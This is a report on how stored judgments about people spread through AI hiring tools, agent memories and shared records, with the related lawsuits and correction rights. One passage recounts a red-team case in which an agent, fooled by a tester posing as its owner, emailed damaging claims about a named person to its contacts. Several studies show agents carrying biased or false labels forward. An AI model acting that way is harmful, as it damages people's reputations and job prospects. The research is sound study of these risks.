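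The 25.9% in the table is a share of Black applicants' applications, including many that the models recommended, so it does not measure how many applicants were wrongly rejected. If the models had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or about 7% of all the applications they submitted. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, or about 4%.

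About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 people had, so they expect their totals to be too low. They also corrected for the false alarms that can come from testing hundreds of positions. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%.

These gaps appeared even though the models never received a name, a race or a résumé, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, offers two guesses about the cause in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*). The first is that how people play the games may act as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and someone near the poverty line may have a very different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal. The second is that the models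 learned from companies' existing employees, who may not be diverse.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, goes further and concludes that these tools "increase racial bias". The records can't establish that, because they don't show whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. Bana told Smith that there is "no causal evidence in our paper".

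The racial gaps and the repeated rejections may have a common source. If a game measures something that differs between racial groups for reasons unrelated to work, the stored results can put a person at a disadvantage with every employer they apply to within 330 days. But the size of the gap varied between positions, so the models didn't all use the results in the same way, and a Black applicant who did badly at one company could still do well at another.

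An audit that pools positions can miss these gaps. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example calculation seems to merge data from different positions and even different employers. They recommend testing each position separately. A vendor with many clients holds results for the same person at several companies, so it could also check for systemic rejection, which no single employer can see.

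Vendors have little reason to publish such findings. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union has done for very large online platforms. For now, outsiders depend on voluntary disclosure or on litigation, such as applicants' lawsuits against the vendors Workday and Eightfold.

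## Experiments on judgments that agents store and pass on

The pymetrics database held measurements of people, whereas an agent built on a language model can also store its own judgments about them. A later session or another agent may then read a judgment without the evidence for it. Researchers have only recently begun to test the effects. Most of their experiments cover one part of the process, and few follow what happens to a particular person.

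### From a passing inference to a standing label

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes memory in AI evaluators as a loop in which the agent writes notes, later condenses or reorganizes them, and reads some of them when a new case comes up. Some evaluators keep only working notes on the current case. Others turn past evaluations into lists of typical failures that they apply to later cases.

In an invented example, a candidate asks a recruiting agent whether a post allows flexible hours:

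- Writing: the agent notes "asked about flexible hours, may prefer part-time work".
- Summarizing: some months later, the agent shortens its notes, and this one becomes "prefers part-time work".
- Retrieving: a search for full-time staff brings up the summary without the original question.
- Acting: the agent leaves the candidate off the list and records "unsuitable for full-time posts".

The summary omitted the "may" from the guess, and the source was also missing by the time the agent retrieved it. The memory now also contains a second judgment that seems to support the first, although both come from the same question about hours.

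*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one model writes a judgment and another reads it. Four language models summarized 1,073 artificial résumés for real job postings. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the candidate suited the job. The researchers repeated the summaries with eight names per résumé, chosen to suggest different races and genders. Two models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the résumé, the whole summary or the assessment alone.

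The facts in the summary hardly changed with the candidate's name, but the wording of the assessment sometimes did. When the scoring model, GPT-4o-mini, was given only the assessment, its scores for the same résumé differed by two points or more across the eight names in 14% of cases, compared with 5% when it was given the résumé. Adding the three factual sentences to the assessment reduced the 14% to 6%. The facts helped less in the tenth of cases where the assessments varied most in how much initiative they attributed to the candidate. In those cases, scores differed by two points or more 15% of the time with the whole summary and 7% of the time with the résumé.

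Much of this variation was chance. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name altered the assessment a lot, rerunning the model with the same name also altered it a lot. No racial group consistently fared worse when the scoring models saw only the assessment, so an audit that compared group averages would have found nothing wrong. The experiment did not include lasting memory, but it shows how chance differences in wording can affect a decision once a reader relies on the assessment.

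Condensing the notes can also hide where a judgment came from. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions. The two discussions in each pair differed only in whether one agent was hostile or constructive. Another program kept a running summary for agents that joined later. A standard classifier rated every summary as harmless, yet agents that read the summary of a hostile discussion wrote more hostile replies, even when they saw nothing else.

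In the main version of the test, where agents also saw the message they were answering, the average difference in hostility was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the finished summaries reduced the difference only to 0.09, while removing hostile messages before the summaries were written reduced it to almost nothing. The effect depends heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only about 0.015 even without any cleaning. If assessments of people behave like hostile tone, a summary may remain unfavourable after the word "unreliable" is deleted.

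Errors can also arise when an agent retrieves a memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, includes cases in which an agent wrongly applies a memory about one user to other people. In other cases, an outdated memory influences the answer even though the agent recognizes the newer one. Updating a record may therefore not be enough if the agent can still read the old entry.

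### Prejudice that builds up over a hundred turns

Stored remarks about groups can also affect how an agent judges individuals. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,776 decision scenarios in nine domains, including race, gender, age, religion and disability. In each scenario, an agent gave someone a score from 0 to 100, such as a predicted salary percentile. Versions of a scenario differed only in the person's group.

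The researchers combined six language models with three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta, which organize and retrieve past exchanges differently. Each agent answered 100 ordinary test questions and stored every exchange. In up to 30% of turns, another model had rewritten the question to include a prejudiced remark, such as the user blaming a setback at work on some group, while keeping the question answerable. Every 20 turns, the agent went through the decision scenarios with access to its memory but without storing anything new.

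Ma and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. If three groups average 50, 56 and 62, the bias is 4.9, and if all groups have the same average, it is 0. Bias tended to grow as remarks accumulated, but the amount varied widely between models. It changed little in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and grew more in larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1. It also changed little in the small Llama 3.2 3B, possibly because that model makes less use of any context.

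To test whether prejudice crossed domains, the researchers injected remarks about one domain at a time and measured bias in all nine after 80 turns. Bias increased in 70% of the pairings between the domain of the remarks and another domain. For example, remarks about poor people being unreliable were often followed by lower scores for racial minorities. Remarks about age, however, often reduced other biases. Random fluctuation alone would produce increases in about half of the pairings, so the result indicates that prejudice tends to spread but does not always do so. The researchers measured change from turn 0, when the memory was empty, so some of it may come from having a long memory, whatever its contents.

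As a remedy, Ma and colleagues had a second model, with no memory of its own, check the agent's memories for prejudice. When it detected possible prejudice, it attached a tag naming the kind of bias and its direction, such as "Favoring Youth". The table shows how much bias grew over 80 turns when DeepSeek-V3.1 did the checking.

| Agent's model and memory system | Growth without tags | Growth with tags | Reduction |
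|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 2.55 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.05 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 0.98 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | 2.43 | 1.10 | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | 0.23 | 0.12 | 48% |

Tagging cut the growth by more than half in four of the six combinations and by slightly less in the other two. A standing instruction to stay neutral and ignore biased history reduced it much less, by 4% and 15% for the two models with LangMem. The effect of tagging depended heavily on which model served as the checker. With Llama 3.2 3B as the checker, bias in DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0 grew by 6.25, more than without any tags.

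The paper is inconsistent about when the tagging happens. According to the abstract, memories are tagged when they are written, but in the method section the checker inspects memories that the agent has already retrieved. The difference would matter for a shared record, because a tag stored with an entry reaches everyone who reads the entry, while a tag added at retrieval helps only institutions that run a checker. In either case, the tags mark prejudice against groups, so they can miss a false statement about one person that contains no such prejudice, such as a wrong date of dismissal.

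### A recruiting agent that remembers past choices

Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, tracked bias through each step of a simulated recruiting agent. They created 10,000 job postings and 1,000 recruiters, and gave each recruiter a history of shortlisting people from a collection of real biographies. The agent used versions of GPT-4.1 and could draw on this history at several points. It could add details to the recruiter's request, write a job description from it, search for the 20 closest biographies and re-rank them.

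The researchers measured how much attention men and women would get in the final list, assuming that people look most at the top. First place counted for 14% of the total attention and twentieth place for 3%. The table shows men's share of attention, according to whether the recruiter's history showed a man or a woman on the shortlist.

| How the agent searched | After search, men in history | After search, women in history | After re-ranking, men in history | After re-ranking, women in history |
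|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83% | 61% | 84% | 51% |
| Plain request, limited to ten men and ten women | 53% | 52% | 58% | 40% |
| Request based on history, gender left out | 61% | 37% | 68% | 30% |
| Request based on history, gender included | 61% | 26% | 69% | 21% |
| Request based on history, explicit gender terms removed from all biographies | 55% | 39% | 56% | 40% |

The first row needs care because the two groups of recruiters already differed by 22 percentage points under the plain search, which ignored the recruiter's history. This is probably because recruiters who had shortlisted men were more often hiring in professions with many men. The second row is a better test because both groups started with the same mix of candidates, and re-ranking alone produced a gap of 18 points.

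When the agent used the history throughout, including gender, the gap reached 35 points after the search and 48 after re-ranking. But for recruiters with men in their history, men's share was lower with full use of memory (69%) than with the plain request (84%), so the history didn't simply add to an existing bias in favour of men. Removing explicit gender terms reduced the gap to 16 points, and re-ranking no longer widened it. Words such as "actress" and "waitress" remained, so the agent could still infer some people's gender.

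The agent also treated recruiters' past choices as preferences. About 73% of its summaries of a recruiter's history favoured or disfavoured one gender, and 60.5% of the search requests it wrote mentioned a gender preference. Gharat and colleagues had based the odds of shortlisting a man or a woman on the gender balance in each profession. The agent could therefore store a pattern in the profession as a particular recruiter's preference, which could affect the next search before the agent looked at any candidates.

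Using the history did produce shortlists with candidates more like those the recruiter had chosen before. This similarity is a weak sign of quality, since an agent that copies old choices will achieve it whether or not those choices were good. *Memories That Discriminate*, another study of a hiring agent with memory, likewise found bias entering at several steps, and proposes giving the agent fairness instructions while it works. In Gharat and colleagues' study, the memory was about the recruiter, so a candidate who lost out with one recruiter had no record that could carry over to the next.

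### A bias that spread in one model and not in others

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether bias passes from one agent to another through stored examples, with mixed results. Liu had one agent write four answers to each question and kept the one that a deliberately biased evaluator scored highest. A second agent, with no biased evaluator of its own, then read these stored answers while working on new questions. Liu compared its behaviour with that of an agent that had read answers chosen without the bias, measuring the distance between their scores (0 means no difference).

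In one test, the evaluator preferred long answers. With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent picked up this preference, and the measured distance was 13.2. The distance fell to 2.0 when a language model condensed the memory first. A newer DeepSeek model showed no effect in three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none in a single run.

In the other test, the evaluator preferred answers with signs of authority, such as "studies show". An early run suggested that this preference spread strongly, but all 15 controlled repetitions gave a distance of 0. In at least some of these, the evaluator scored all the candidate answers about equally, so the memory may have held little bias to pass on. The length test was also mild, since answers chosen for length averaged 298 words and the others 290. The newer models' resistance is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would respond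 to a strong, explicit judgment.

Liu's explanation for the effect of condensing may help predict what happens to judgments about people. A summary shortens long answers, which removes a preference for length, but it keeps phrases that carry the main claim. In Liu's tests, summarizing increased the signs of authority from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words. A summary of an interview would keep a phrase like "unlikely to stay" more readily than the hesitations and context around it.

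### Agents that tell each other about individuals

In another group of experiments, agents form opinions of other individual agents and share them. The researchers mostly want to know whether reputation makes groups cooperate.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet for 20 agents that use GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a description of its partner with a score from −1 to 1. It may also gossip about the partner, and it decides whether to stay in contact. The agents played three games:

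- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing.
- In an energy-saving programme, everyone benefits if others take part, but taking part is inconvenient.
- In an investment game, one agent hands over money that doubles, and the other can share it as promised or keep more.

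| What agents could do | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Form reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The figures are rates of cooperation at the end of the game. Reputation accounted for most of the difference in cooperation, and gossip added little once agents could keep their own assessments. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones. In the energy game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so these agents had few chances to spread unfair accusations.

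Gossip matters more when agents never meet the same partner twice. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a donation game in which one agent can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, but with a different partner. If others help only those with a clean record, a donor who pays *c* now can expect *b* in the next round. With a discount factor γ, which is the present value of one point received a round later, helping pays when

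γ × *b* ≥ *c*

This works only if future partners learn what the donor did. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the recipient tells everyone through gossip, in words that range from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, agents based on six of the eight language models never helped, and those based on the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, agents helped 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could send only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. For several models, it stayed lower even when the meaning was agreed, so the words carried useful information that the number alone did not.

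Models may disagree about who deserves a bad reputation even when given the same facts. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Each description came with the model's own earlier opinion of the other person, good or bad, and the model rated the potential helper. Almost all models rated people who helped a good person as good and people who refused as bad. They disagreed about how to rate someone who helped or refused to help a person with a bad reputation.

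The researchers then simulated a population in which everyone applied the same rule and successful strategies spread. The table shows four standard rules for judging someone who meets a person with a bad reputation, and the level of cooperation each rule produces when everyone shares the same opinions.

| Rule | Helping a "bad" person is | Refusing a "bad" person is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
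| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between the first two rules. Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging, and a few models leaned partly towards shunning. The rules have different consequences for someone with an undeserved bad label. Under the first two, others can help that person without getting a bad label themselves. Under stern judging, anyone who helps the person gets a bad label too. Under shunning, every potential donor who meets the person gets one, whether or not they help.

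A shared record can help a group a great deal, but the benefit depends on how its members judge one another. Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced the most cooperation when everyone had the same information, but almost none when each individual kept private opinions. Stern judging depends on agreement, because refusing to cooperate with someone looks justified only to observers who also think that person is bad. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image score, produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

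### When the label is wrong

Under all four rules that Pires and colleagues simulated, someone with a bad label can recover by helping a person in good standing, and the game regularly gives everyone turns as a donor in which to do so. A rejected job applicant doesn't get that chance, because the employer who rejected them will not see their work. The cooperation figures are also population averages, so they don't show what happened to individuals with a mistaken label.

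The main experiments with RepuNet include no agent with an undeserved bad reputation. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding two colluders who never helped, praised each other and falsely accused the other agents. With most models, the other agents still earned more on average than the colluders, partly because they could compare gossip with their own experience. But the average can stay high even if one falsely accused agent loses many donations. And unlike these agents, an employer considering a stranger has no past experience with that person to compare with an accusation.

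*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested whether agents rely on a group label when better evidence contradicts it. Agents chose between a member of their own group who had been stingy towards them and an outsider who had been generous. Eleven of the 15 models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group. More capable models may therefore disregard a group label when they can see a clear record that contradicts it. The study doesn't show what they do when they have only the label.

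The best evidence for that situation comes from *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Six agents wrote facts about invented situations into a shared memory over six rounds. Another agent then answered questions using only that memory. When the memory contained one false statement and nothing to contradict it, the agent repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests, with little difference between small open models and Claude Opus 5.

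Storing a true statement beside the false one helped a lot. The agent then gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and mentioned both answers in another 29%. With three or more false entries beside one true one, the rate of purely false answers rose again to 42%. An accurate note added to someone's file may thus lose much of its effect if copies of the old claim remain.

Li and colleagues also compared rules for what may enter the memory. Rules that required two separate sources and ignored close copies excluded a larger share of true statements than of false ones. They also admitted reworded copies. A rule that admitted only statements from sources marked as authoritative did better, with false answers in 6% to 9% of tests. But when a false statement carried that mark, the rule admitted it, and the final agent repeated it in 70% of tests. A large employer's mistaken verdict could pass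 such a filter in the same way if the employer were marked as authoritative.

Reading the shared memory made agents repeat one another. Claude Opus 5 agents produced 8.3 statements per run when they could read the memory and 2.2 when they couldn't, but the total number of false entries was almost the same (28 and 27). The extra statements mostly added agreement without new evidence, as in an informational cascade. Anyone who counted matching entries would overestimate how well supported a claim was.

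An agent can also pass on an accusation against a person. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester posed as an agent's owner, made up an emergency involving serious claims about a named person, and told the agent to warn others. The agent emailed the claims to everyone on its contact list and to others, and tried to post them on Moltbook, a site for AI agents. This was a single case, the agent was following instructions, and the testers didn't measure whether any recipient later treated the person differently.

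### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given copies of one model at separate institutions a shared memory of the same people and then measured how rejections spread. Li and colleagues' study uses a shared memory, but its entries are not about people, and the agent that answers has no other source of information. An employer would normally also have the application, which might or might not outweigh a bad note. Gharat and colleagues' agent judges applicants but remembers only recruiters. In the reputation games, agents share opinions of individuals, but those individuals can improve their records by continuing to act.

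Researchers could fill the gap with existing tools by sending the same applications to ten copies of a model, each acting for a different employer. They could use résumés like those Castleman and colleagues used, where the better candidate is known. One group of copies would have no shared memory, a second would share only facts about the applicants, and a third would share those facts and earlier verdicts. Comparing the first two groups would show how much shared facts add to the agreement that comes from using the same model, and comparing the last two would show how much the verdicts add. The researchers could also plant a false verdict about a strong candidate and count how many later employers repeat it, with and without a correction beside it.

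The results would replace the earlier numerical examples' assumption about how often one employer copies another's verdict. Real agents might ignore an old verdict, follow it completely, or weigh it alongside the application.

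## Court cases, and the right to see and correct a stored judgment

Some job applicants who suspect that one company's software judged them at many employers have gone to court. A lawsuit can force a vendor to reveal records that outsiders would not otherwise see, though it can take years. In the two main American cases, no court has yet decided whether the vendor did what the applicants allege.

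### Kistler v. Eightfold

Eightfold AI, a Californian company, sells software that ranks job applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued it in January 2026 on behalf of everyone in the United States its tools had assessed. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* (2026), they allege that Eightfold builds a hidden dossier on each applicant from the application, the employer's records and outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. The software gives the applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and employers typically look only at people with high scores.

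According to the complaint, the score is based on the person's skills, which job titles they are likely to hold in future, how likely they are to join a company of that kind, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and successful employees. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications combines these into a prediction of success.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. Since 2022 she has applied to PayPal, Microsoft, Netflix and other Eightfold customers, and she says none of her applications through Eightfold led to an interview. Bhaumik, who has worked in project management for over ten years, received an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after applying. Neither woman received a copy of any report about her.

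The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's privacy policy to allege that the company keeps applicants' data and can use it to assess them for other jobs. The policy covers inferences about a person's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes", which are stored judgments. The complaint contains no example of such an inference moving from one employer to another. Eightfold describes the Match Score as the fit between a candidate and one position, so a score of 2 at PayPal wouldn't automatically become a 2 at Microsoft. The profile used to produce the score is more likely to carry over.

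Kistler and Bhaumik base their case on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law that covers much more than credit. They don't claim that the scores are biased. The law applies to *consumer reporting agencies*, which assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A *consumer report* is any communication from such an agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or personal characteristics and is used to help decide whether they get credit, insurance or a job. If Match Scores are consumer reports, applicants have a right to see and dispute the information in their files. The immediate claim is only that Eightfold supplied reports without first making employers certify that they would follow the law's rules on notice and consent.

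Eightfold denies being a reporting agency. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July brief, the company added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The case has moved to a federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by around the start of September, when the law firm Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

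Earlier law gives some support to each side. In 2015 a magistrate judge dismissed FCRA claims over a LinkedIn feature that showed employers people who might know a candidate, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn’s Reference Searches* (2015) explains that the employer still had to contact those people to learn anything useful. An employer can use a Match Score without contacting anyone. But ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that a court could treat the software as an internal tool if most of its data comes from the employer. The same article notes that reports containing opinions and predictions have sometimes counted as consumer reports, so an algorithmic score isn't automatically outside the FCRA.

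In 2024 the CFPB, a US regulator, published guidance that supported the applicants' side of this argument. It said a vendor could be a reporting agency if it produced scores using data from sources other than the employer receiving them, including the vendor's other customers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but as Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) points out, the statute hasn't changed. Polenberg (2026) argues in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* that legislators should settle the matter instead of courts stretching an old law.

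The CFPB's test would cover a shared record more easily than a shared model. Suppose a vendor gives 50 employers the same model but assesses each application using only what that employer supplies. An applicant could get 50 identical rejections, yet the vendor would have a good argument that it had reported nothing about the applicant to anyone.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit deals more directly with repeated rejection. He sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for 80 to 100 jobs at employers using Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

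The number of rejections can't show what caused them. If 80 employers each rejected 90% of applicants independently, only 0.02% of people who applied to all of them would be rejected everywhere. If each rejected 98%, the figure would be 20%. Rates that high are normal for jobs with thousands of applicants, so proof would have to come from records of how the software treated Mobley and others at the screening stage.

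The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, and that July it allowed the amended complaint to proceed. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found that Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated to it the rejection of some candidates and the advancement of others. Under this theory, applicants can hold one vendor responsible for its part in decisions at many employers, instead of suing each employer.

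In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age claim together. In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the relevant part of federal age discrimination law protects only existing employees. That May, a magistrate judge ruled that some bias tests prepared at the request of Workday's lawyers might be confidential, but the underlying data on how the tools performed was not. That data could let the plaintiffs' experts check whether the same people failed at many employers, as Bommasani and colleagues did with pymetrics's voluntary help.

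The ruling of 22 June 2026 went mostly against Workday. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that California's discrimination law may apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Judge Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses signs of medical leave to screen out people with disabilities. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

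These rulings decide which claims may go forward, not whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The parties were still exchanging evidence in late summer.

Even if Mobley wins, systemic rejection won't be illegal in itself, because he has to show that the software disadvantaged a legally protected group. Creel and Hellman's "algorithmic Job", whom every employer rejects because of some quirk unrelated to race, age or disability, would have no claim under these laws. Kistler's theory could help such a person, because everyone has the right to see and dispute their report, but it wouldn't help someone whose report is accurate.

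### How to correct a credit report

Credit reporting is the best-developed American system for correcting records that many institutions share. When a report affects an application for work, the law provides for these steps:

1. Notice. The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get written permission. If it then plans to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first send them a copy and a description of their rights. After the rejection, it must name the agency that supplied the report.
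2. Access. The applicant can ask the agency for the information in their file, its sources, and the names of those who obtained a report for employment purposes in the previous two years.
3. Dispute. The applicant tells the agency which item is wrong and can send evidence. The agency has five business days to pass the dispute to the *furnisher*, the lender, former employer or other body that supplied the item.
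4. Reinvestigation. The agency normally has 30 days to check the item. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. If it stands by the item, the applicant can add a short statement to the file.
5. Notice to recipients. After a deletion, the applicant can have the agency notify employers who received the report in the previous two years, and other recipients from the previous six months.

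The third and fourth steps give the applicant an advantage that people rarely have in a dispute with an institution, because the agency has to remove an item that nobody can verify, even if the applicant can't prove it false. The law also generally bars agencies from reporting adverse items, other than criminal convictions, after seven years.

The last step is weaker because the agency notifies past recipients only if the applicant asks, and the employer doesn't have to reopen its decision. An applicant may therefore get the report corrected after the job has gone to someone else.

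### How well disputes work

The best evidence comes from a 2012 report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. FTC researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit agencies. About 26% disputed at least one potentially serious error, and about four in five of those, or 21% of all participants, got at least one report changed. The corrections altered the credit scores of 13% of participants, and 5% moved into a better risk category that could have made borrowing cheaper.

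These people had help that most applicants don't get. The FTC's 2015 follow-up report covered 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up disputing it. Some may have been mistaken, but the study shows that persistence affects who gets a correction.

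The reinvestigation can also be shallow. In 2012 the CFPB reported that the three agencies settled only about 15% of disputes themselves and sent the rest to furnishers. If a furnisher only compares the dispute with its own faulty record, it will confirm the error. The law firm Orrick (2025) describes a CFPB lawsuit alleging that one credit reporting agency failed to delete unverified information and put deleted information back into files. The court let those claims proceed but dismissed others because the CFPB had not adequately alleged substantial harm. One of the dismissed claims alleged that the agency merely forwarded disputes on an automated form and adopted the furnisher's answer while ignoring further evidence.

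Credit disputes are a favourable test of the right to correct a record, because the three agencies are well known, most entries concern debts and payments that somebody can check, and consumers can get their reports without first being turned down. No comparable study has followed people who disputed a hiring score. There is also little litigation over hiring scores, and Claims Journal's report on the Workday case suggests one reason is that many applicants don't know when employers use AI.

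### Access and correction in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers organizations whether or not they count as reporting agencies. People can ask any organization subject to the regulation for the personal data it holds about them (Article 15) and ask it to correct inaccurate data (Article 16). An organization that corrects data must tell each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort (Article 19). Unlike the American rule on past recipients, this duty applies even if the person doesn't request it.

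Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organization may make them only in limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent or where a contract requires it. In those two cases the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A vendor could try to avoid these rules by arguing that it only supplies a score and its client makes the decision. The client could reply that it doesn't know how the vendor arrived at the score.

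The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights of the factors as a trade secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The person can then turn to the company that made the judgment. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a hiring vendor if employers discard everyone with a low score, but less clearly if recruiters actually examine those applications.

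*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A formula alone wouldn't be enough, but the assessor could, for example, explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. If it claimed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh the competing interests.

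These rights concern one person's data and one decision. They don't entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether other employers used the same model, and correcting a file at one employer wouldn't change a preference built into the model's weights.

### Duties in force in late 2026

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring. The ban covers scores based on people's behaviour or personality over time if the scores lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. It could apply to some judgments carried from one setting to another, such as a landlord refusing a tenant because of a score derived from the tenant's social life. It doesn't ban ordinary assessments of job applicants or borrowers.

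Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Recruitment and credit scoring are on the high-risk list. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements for such uses until as late as December 2027. The GDPR is therefore a firmer basis for an applicant's request for now. The AI Act also has no right of correction of its own.

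American state laws mostly require notice. The following dates come from Epstein Becker Green's review.

| Place | In force by December 2026 | Starts later |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Employers must tell applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring | |
| New York City | Notice and bias audits for automated hiring tools | |
| California | Discrimination rules cover automated hiring systems | January 2027: more disclosure, and a right to opt out with exceptions |
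| Colorado | | January 2027: notice and disclosure |
| Connecticut | Employers must say whether AI contributed to a mass layoff | October 2027: notice to applicants, including the tool's name and the kinds of data it uses |
| Texas | Ban on using AI with intent to discriminate | |

Colorado's law replaced a stricter one, which would have required risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments but never took effect. In June 2026, Illinois withdrew proposed rules that would have made employers name the AI product and its developer. An Illinois applicant may therefore learn that ten employers used AI, but not that all ten used the same product. Connecticut's future notice will include the product's trade name, but perhaps not the name of the language model inside it.

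### One false label in four places

One error can leave several records to correct, as in this invented example. Maria resigned from a shop after seven months, but a clerk picked the wrong code and recorded a dismissal for misconduct. A background-checking company put this in a summary, which a hiring vendor used to build a profile of her. An employer rejected her because of the vendor's score, and its recruiting agent kept a note in case she applied again.

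| Where the label is | What it has become | What happens if the shop corrects its file |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's personnel file | "Dismissed for misconduct" | The entry is now right |
| Background checker's summary | "Conduct problem in last job" | No change unless the shop or Maria reports the mistake |
| Vendor's profile | "Low reliability", and a score of 2 instead of 4 | No change unless the vendor gets the new facts and recalculates |
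| Employer's agent memory | "Weak candidate, do not prioritize" | No change unless someone links the note to the old score |

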